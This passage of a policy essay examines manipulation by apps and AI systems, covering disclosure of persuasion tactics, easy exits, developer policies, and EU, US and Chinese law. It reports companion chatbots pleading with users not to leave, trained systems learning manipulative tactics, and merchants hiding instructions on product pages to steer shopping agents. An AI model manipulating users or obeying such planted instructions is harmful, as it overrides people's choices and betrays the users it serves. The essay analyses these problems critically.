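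A bigger obstacle is finding out what to disclose. The chatbot in the experiment chose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. When two researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an automatic classifier's labels hardly agreed with theirs. A company can't yet reliably label tactics that its system picked up in training, though it can disclose an aim that it gave the system.

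The commercial cost of disclosure is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence on whether transparency affects how many users stay.

### Making it easy to leave

Obstruction was among the most effective dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, so removing it should prevent many unwanted purchases and renewals. A company that follows the fourth rule loses the money it collected from people who had tried to leave, but only the company has reason to regret that. A sludge audit can measure this loss.

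For AI systems, leaving has to mean more than cancelling an account. People who switched off the algorithm on X, for example, were probably still following some accounts it had introduced them to. To let people leave properly, a ranked feed would list the accounts they had followed through its suggestions and offer to unfollow them. A companion chatbot would end the conversation when the user said goodbye. The company may lose less by this than it expects, since manipulative replies made many people in De Freitas's experiment more inclined to give up the app.

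Making a system easy to leave protects people less when they have no alternative. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues raise a similar problem with consent, which means less if no other system can do the same job.

### Asking users, and who uses the controls

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could show people what it has inferred about them. If it told a man that he seemed to like 1970s musicals, he could reply that he only watched them with his mother, and the system could treat those evenings as an exception. Ashton and Franklin also distinguish disliking one's own taste from wanting to lose it. Someone with a guilty pleasure may be happy to keep it, so a system should ask people which tastes they want to have in the future as well as how they feel about their current ones.

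Most people won't go looking for such settings. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often make little use of controls over ranking, although the choices they make with them agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Volunteers in experiments used such controls more. About a quarter of the volunteers in the X experiment had already chosen the chronological feed, and most of those offered Allcott's tool used it, with the researchers' guidance. A short question at a quiet moment may therefore reach many people who would never open a settings page.

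A company that learns what people want only from how they use its controls will learn mostly about the few who use them often. Surveying a random sample of users avoids this and can show whether the default suits the people who never change it.

Some controls would be costly to a platform if everyone used them. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. The company loses less if few people use such a control, so it has a reason to offer the control but not to remind users about it.

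### Teaching or telling

The sixth rule depends on what the person wants. Withholding the best move suited the chess students because they wanted to learn. Someone who asks whether they can take two medicines together needs an answer, with reasons they can check. A pharmacology lesson would only delay them. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that people often give up some control to reach a goal, as when they follow a recipe.

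An assistant can ask someone once whether they want to learn how to do a task or just want it done, but their answer may change. A student who chose to learn in September may want the answers the night before an exam. The assistant could give her the answers and tell her what she is likely to lose.

Withholding the answer doesn't always teach people anything, and it didn't with the mathematics tutor that offered hints. A company that claims to build competence should therefore test how well people do without its help. Teaching people needn't drive them away, since the chess students without the answer button also finished more training games.

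### Watching the people most at risk

Averages can hide serious harm. Suppose an update to the video app gives 99% of a million users an extra minute of sleep and the other 1% an hour less. Users gain about 23 seconds on average, although 10,000 of them lose an hour. A trained system might learn to use its most harmful tactics only on the people they work on.

Small tests will miss rare harms. If a feature seriously harms one user in a thousand, a company has to follow about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. It also needs to choose its measures carefully. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking can alter how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A company would learn more by counting specific harms, such as nights when someone overrode her own bedtime limit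 five times.

Susser suggests that because large teams build these systems, perhaps nobody feels responsible for what the systems do to people, which is a reason to put one person in charge. He also describes a case that shows why checks at launch aren't enough. Uber's app used to show drivers coloured maps of busy areas with the exact extra pay on offer. An audit of that version would have found little wrong, but in 2015 Uber kept the colours and removed the figures, so drivers who had learned to trust the map might travel to an area without knowing what they would earn.

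Susser makes a moral case for a strict duty of care but offers no evidence on how well monitoring prevents harm. The cost is also unknown, and would depend mostly on how many profitable features a company had to withdraw.

### Where the rules conflict

The rule about easy exits is aimed at delays that a company imposes for its own benefit, so it doesn't forbid a delay that users choose to protect a past request from a present one. Alice, for example, could have the assistant require a day's notice before lifting her rule about fast food. She should still be able to cancel her subscription to the assistant at once.

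Penalizing an AI system for shifting users' preferences also penalizes it for making changes that users request. If a woman asks a music app to help her enjoy opera, the app will be penalized if it succeeds. Designers could exempt changes that users ask for, but the app would then have an incentive to prompt such requests. The exemption should therefore cover only requests that the system being trained had no part in prompting.

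Disclosure can add friction for users. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM. Participants hardly used a panel that listed every tactic, and repeated warnings seemed likely to become a burden. The team settled on one compulsory notice, with the details a click away. This design suits a conversation with a stranger's chatbot better than daily use, where people would soon dismiss the notice without reading it.

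Monitoring an AI system for harm requires information about which users are lonely, sleepless or short of money, and a company could use the same information to exploit them. The monitoring team should therefore keep those records from the team that trains the system, and report only the problems that team has to fix.

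## What do developers' own rules and the law require?

Companies can adopt rules like these voluntarily, but some governments now require them to. By late 2026 the leading developers of chat assistants had published policies on manipulation. The European Union had banned the most harmful forms of manipulation and was debating a much broader law on the design of websites and apps.

### What developers promise

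OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 editions forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and count psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. An assistant can therefore steer someone without lying to them or pressuring them. The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter users and not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do.

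Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits Claude to influence beliefs by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. This standard is close to rational persuasion but leaves room for feelings that fit the situation. The constitution also says that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This treats concealment as a symptom of manipulation rather than its definition, which avoids the counterexample of the nagging teenager, who manipulates openly.

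Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. But an assistant can influence what its users endorse, so this standard is circular in the same way as Frankfurt's.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the framework's capability threshold for manipulation if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A companion chatbot's plea for a user not to leave falls far below this threshold. The framework covers what the company does about dangerous models and offers little guidance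 on how an assistant should treat a single user in everyday conversation.

The companies differ most on advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users. It promised to label them, to keep them from influencing answers and not to optimise for time spent. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would carry no advertisements, partly because advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention. Google already sold advertisements alongside AI answers in its search engine, though Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that it had no plans for them in the Gemini app. OpenAI's promise about answers addresses bias, but a company paid for each advertisement still earns more when conversations run longer. Subscriptions weaken that incentive but don't remove it, since customers who feel attached are less likely to cancel.

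Companies mostly check their own compliance. Outsiders can test how a model responds, but they can't see what its training rewarded or read its conversations with the public. However, breaking a published promise may count as deceiving consumers, which regulators can act against.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a case meets all three of these conditions:

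- **Technique.** The AI system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion.** The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- **Harm.** The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

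Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, again where this materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely. A system that picked out people in debt and sold them ruinous loans could break this rule even if it was completely open about the terms.

The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the requirement of intent, which is hard for software to meet. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind courts, weaken that requirement by recognising that a system can pick up manipulative techniques that nobody designed, from its training data or from human ratings. The Act's preamble adds that nobody has to have intended the harm. The law is therefore closer to accounts of manipulation based on its effect on a person's judgement than to Noggle's.

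The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday cases. When the chatbot tells the woman with the eleven o'clock rule that it will be lonely, it may well be using a manipulative technique, and she may stay when she would have left, but losing half an hour's sleep is not significant harm. The guidelines do allow for harm that accumulates, so a companion that made an unwell user dependent over several months could fall under the ban. Open persuasion and ordinary advertising that complies with other laws do not. The reader whose feed slowly made her lose interest in politics would have no case, because nobody can identify an injury. In effect, the ban rests on the welfarist objection that manipulation harms people, so it doesn't help someone who objects on Kantian grounds to being used.

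National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Digital Services Act and the endless feed

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies whether or not the design uses AI or causes harm. The preamble calls such designs dark patterns, but Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) notes that EU law had no official definition of the term that reached beyond online platforms. The article excludes practices already covered by EU data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the main EU law against misleading and aggressive selling, so it doesn't cover many of the tricks that shops use.

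In July 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the DSA, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. Meta can still respond to the finding. If the Commission confirms it, a platform could be in breach because of how its ordinary features hold people's attention, even if it didn't trick anyone into a particular decision.

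Apple, Google, TikTok and others cited existing rules of this kind when they told the Commission that it needed no new law. EUobserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* replies that enforcement is too slow, because proving manipulation takes years and new features appear in the meantime. In a brief for the DSA Observatory (2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that the DSA's scope is too narrow to prevent harmful design.

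### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments may change it. The Commission says in its explanatory memorandum that the 2005 directive predates the attention economy, personalisation and subscription-based digital services. The new act would replace that directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The regulation would apply from 12 months after it enters into force.

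Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would forbid businesses from running an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording follows the Digital Services Act but covers every trader with an online interface, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A regulator would need to show only that the interface was likely to affect consumers in this way, not that the business had bad intentions or caused significant harm.

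An annex lists ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances. They include false claims that a product is nearly sold out, fake notifications, and pre-ticked boxes that commit people to paying for extras. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also lists designs that shame people for declining what benefits the business. The Commission could extend the list without a new law. Most nudges would remain legal, since the only defaults on the list are those that treat silence as consent to pay.

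According to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*, the Commission says that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps use manipulative tactics, and that these cost consumers €10.3 billion a year. That percentage is far higher than Mathur and colleagues', but the two studies probably counted different things, so the difference doesn't show that dark patterns have spread.

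Tailored influence gets less attention. The proposal would forbid advertising based on profiles of known minors or on sensitive data, such as health records. It would also forbid personalised prices likely to harm minors or vulnerable people. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the option favoured in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but that the article on advertising omits this ban. Only the general wording of Article 10 might cover an app that learned when a healthy adult was too tired to resist.

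Article 34 would give regulators better access to evidence by letting a court or authority order a company to disclose how a practice is designed, how it works and how it affects consumers. The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) says that a refusal could count against the company. An obvious request would be for the number of people who give up halfway through cancelling, which outside auditors can't see.

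### Switches for addictive features

Article 17 covers products that are designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be expected to. Adults would be able to switch off four kinds of feature:

- autoplay, and content that continues without regular stopping points
- notifications unrelated to the person's own activity
- rewards for using the product at set times or more often
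- features that simulate personal relationships and encourage continued use.

According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the preamble connects the last of these to AI companions and general chatbots. So the woman with the eleven o'clock rule could turn off her video app's autoplay, the news app's endless feed and perhaps the chatbot's pleas. The controls must be accessible and effective, which should rule out a switch five screens deep.

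The proposal doesn't define excessive use. The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* suggests that a company's own records may resolve this, since a business that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim it didn't foresee the effect. This would cover the news app's layout, even though nobody meant it to be hard to leave.

DSA authorities would supervise these switches on online platforms, and AI Act authorities would supervise them in chatbots. For children, a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, would regulate addictive design on social networks, video-sharing platforms, games and chatbots.

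### Cancelling, and reaching a person

A free trial could become a paid subscription only after a reminder and the customer's express agreement. Traders selling online would have to provide a clearly visible function labelled "terminate the contract here", and ending a contract could not be more burdensome than making one.

This is a narrower test than Sunstein's excessive friction, and it is easier to apply because it only requires comparing two processes, not judging the purpose of each step. It can also be too strict. Read literally, it would forbid even the shortened cancellation process in the earlier example, where the extra minute protected the account. The proposal also bans repeated requests to reconsider, which would probably rule out the three special offers in the original process but might allow a single one.

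The rules on renewal reminders protect subscribers less than they seem to. According to the National Law Review, the reminder for a contract shorter than six months must arrive at least a week before the renewal that brings the total length to six months, or before the tenth renewal if that is sooner. Someone with a £10 monthly contract might hear nothing until shortly before her fifth renewal, when she has already paid £50.

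Article 25 would give existing customers the right to speak to a human, free of charge, when other channels are ineffective. They would have to ask for it, so it would do little for people who get worn out by a chatbot and close the window. It also leaves room for argument about when a chatbot has failed, and a company that scores its chatbot by how few customers it transfers has an incentive to decide that the chatbot could still help.

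### Assistants that buy things

Article 26 deals with software that can make purchases for its user. On first use, the provider would have to ask whether she wants to confirm every contract, only certain ones (such as those above a set price), or leave everything to the software. She could change her answer at any time.

An exception applies when the provider has a conflict of interest. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has some other stake in the sale, the assistant must disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she has told it to act alone. An assistant funded by commissions would therefore have to ask before reordering coffee, while one funded by subscriptions could reorder it without asking. The rule addresses the same conflict that makes some choice engines hard to trust. William Fry points out that a shop's own assistant might never be able to buy from the shop's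 catalogue without asking.

The proposal offers less protection when someone else manipulates the assistant. Article 10 covers interfaces that manipulate consumers, and William Fry notes that it doesn't mention merchants who target the software, for example by hiding instructions on a product page. Whether the general rules would apply depends on whether the assistant's decision counts as the consumer's. Cherep's experiments suggest this gap matters, since AI agents are easy to steer. National law would also determine who pays when an assistant misunderstands its instructions.

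### Off-switches or safe defaults

The sharpest dispute is over Article 17, because the features it covers would stay on until someone turned them off. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, defends this as proportionate, saying that many people want these features and that "for adults, we want choice and transparency". Broadcasters and publishers had gone further in an April letter to the Commission. News Ghana's *European Media Giants Warn EU Digital Law Must Target Big Tech* reports that they argued autoplay and recommender systems are not inherently harmful and bring in revenue the media depend on.

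Critics want the features off until a user turns them on. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, said that an off-switch puts all the responsibility on users when the apps are designed to undermine their choice. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak called the opt-out a "historic mistake", as The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports. The consumer organisation BEUC, in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the digital rights group EDRi, in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), had both asked for safe defaults. Most participants in the Commission's public consultation had too, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Issues Responses To Digital Fairness Consultation* (2026), though people who answer such consultations are not typical users.

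The critics have the better evidence about behaviour, because few people use the controls that platforms offer. An off-switch would mostly help those determined enough to look for it. Virkkunen's point about what people want also has support, since many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were content with their phone use. But turning autoplay off by default would barely inconvenience such people if they could turn it back on with one tap. The company would also have a reason to remind them of that option, whereas it has no reason to remind anyone about an off-switch. But it might remind users every evening until they gave in.

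Article 26 contains a possible compromise. People using a shopping assistant for the first time must say how much freedom it should have, and a video app could similarly ask new users whether the next episode should start automatically. Users would not have to find a setting, and the company could not treat their silence as an answer. Regulators would still have to watch how the company worded the question, although Article 10 would already forbid it to make one answer sound shameful.

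### Companion chatbots in the United States and China

American states have concentrated on disclosure and suicide prevention. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind users during long sessions that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. It lets people injured by a violation sue. Both laws address false beliefs and acute danger more than users' attachment to their AI companions.

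China's approach comes closer to regulating preferences. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' minds or make them dependent. Services also had to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and companion services could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave. The final rules took effect in July 2026. Under the draft, a chatbot would have to let the woman leave when she typed goodnight, whereas California's companion law would let it keep urging her to stay, provided she knew it was software.
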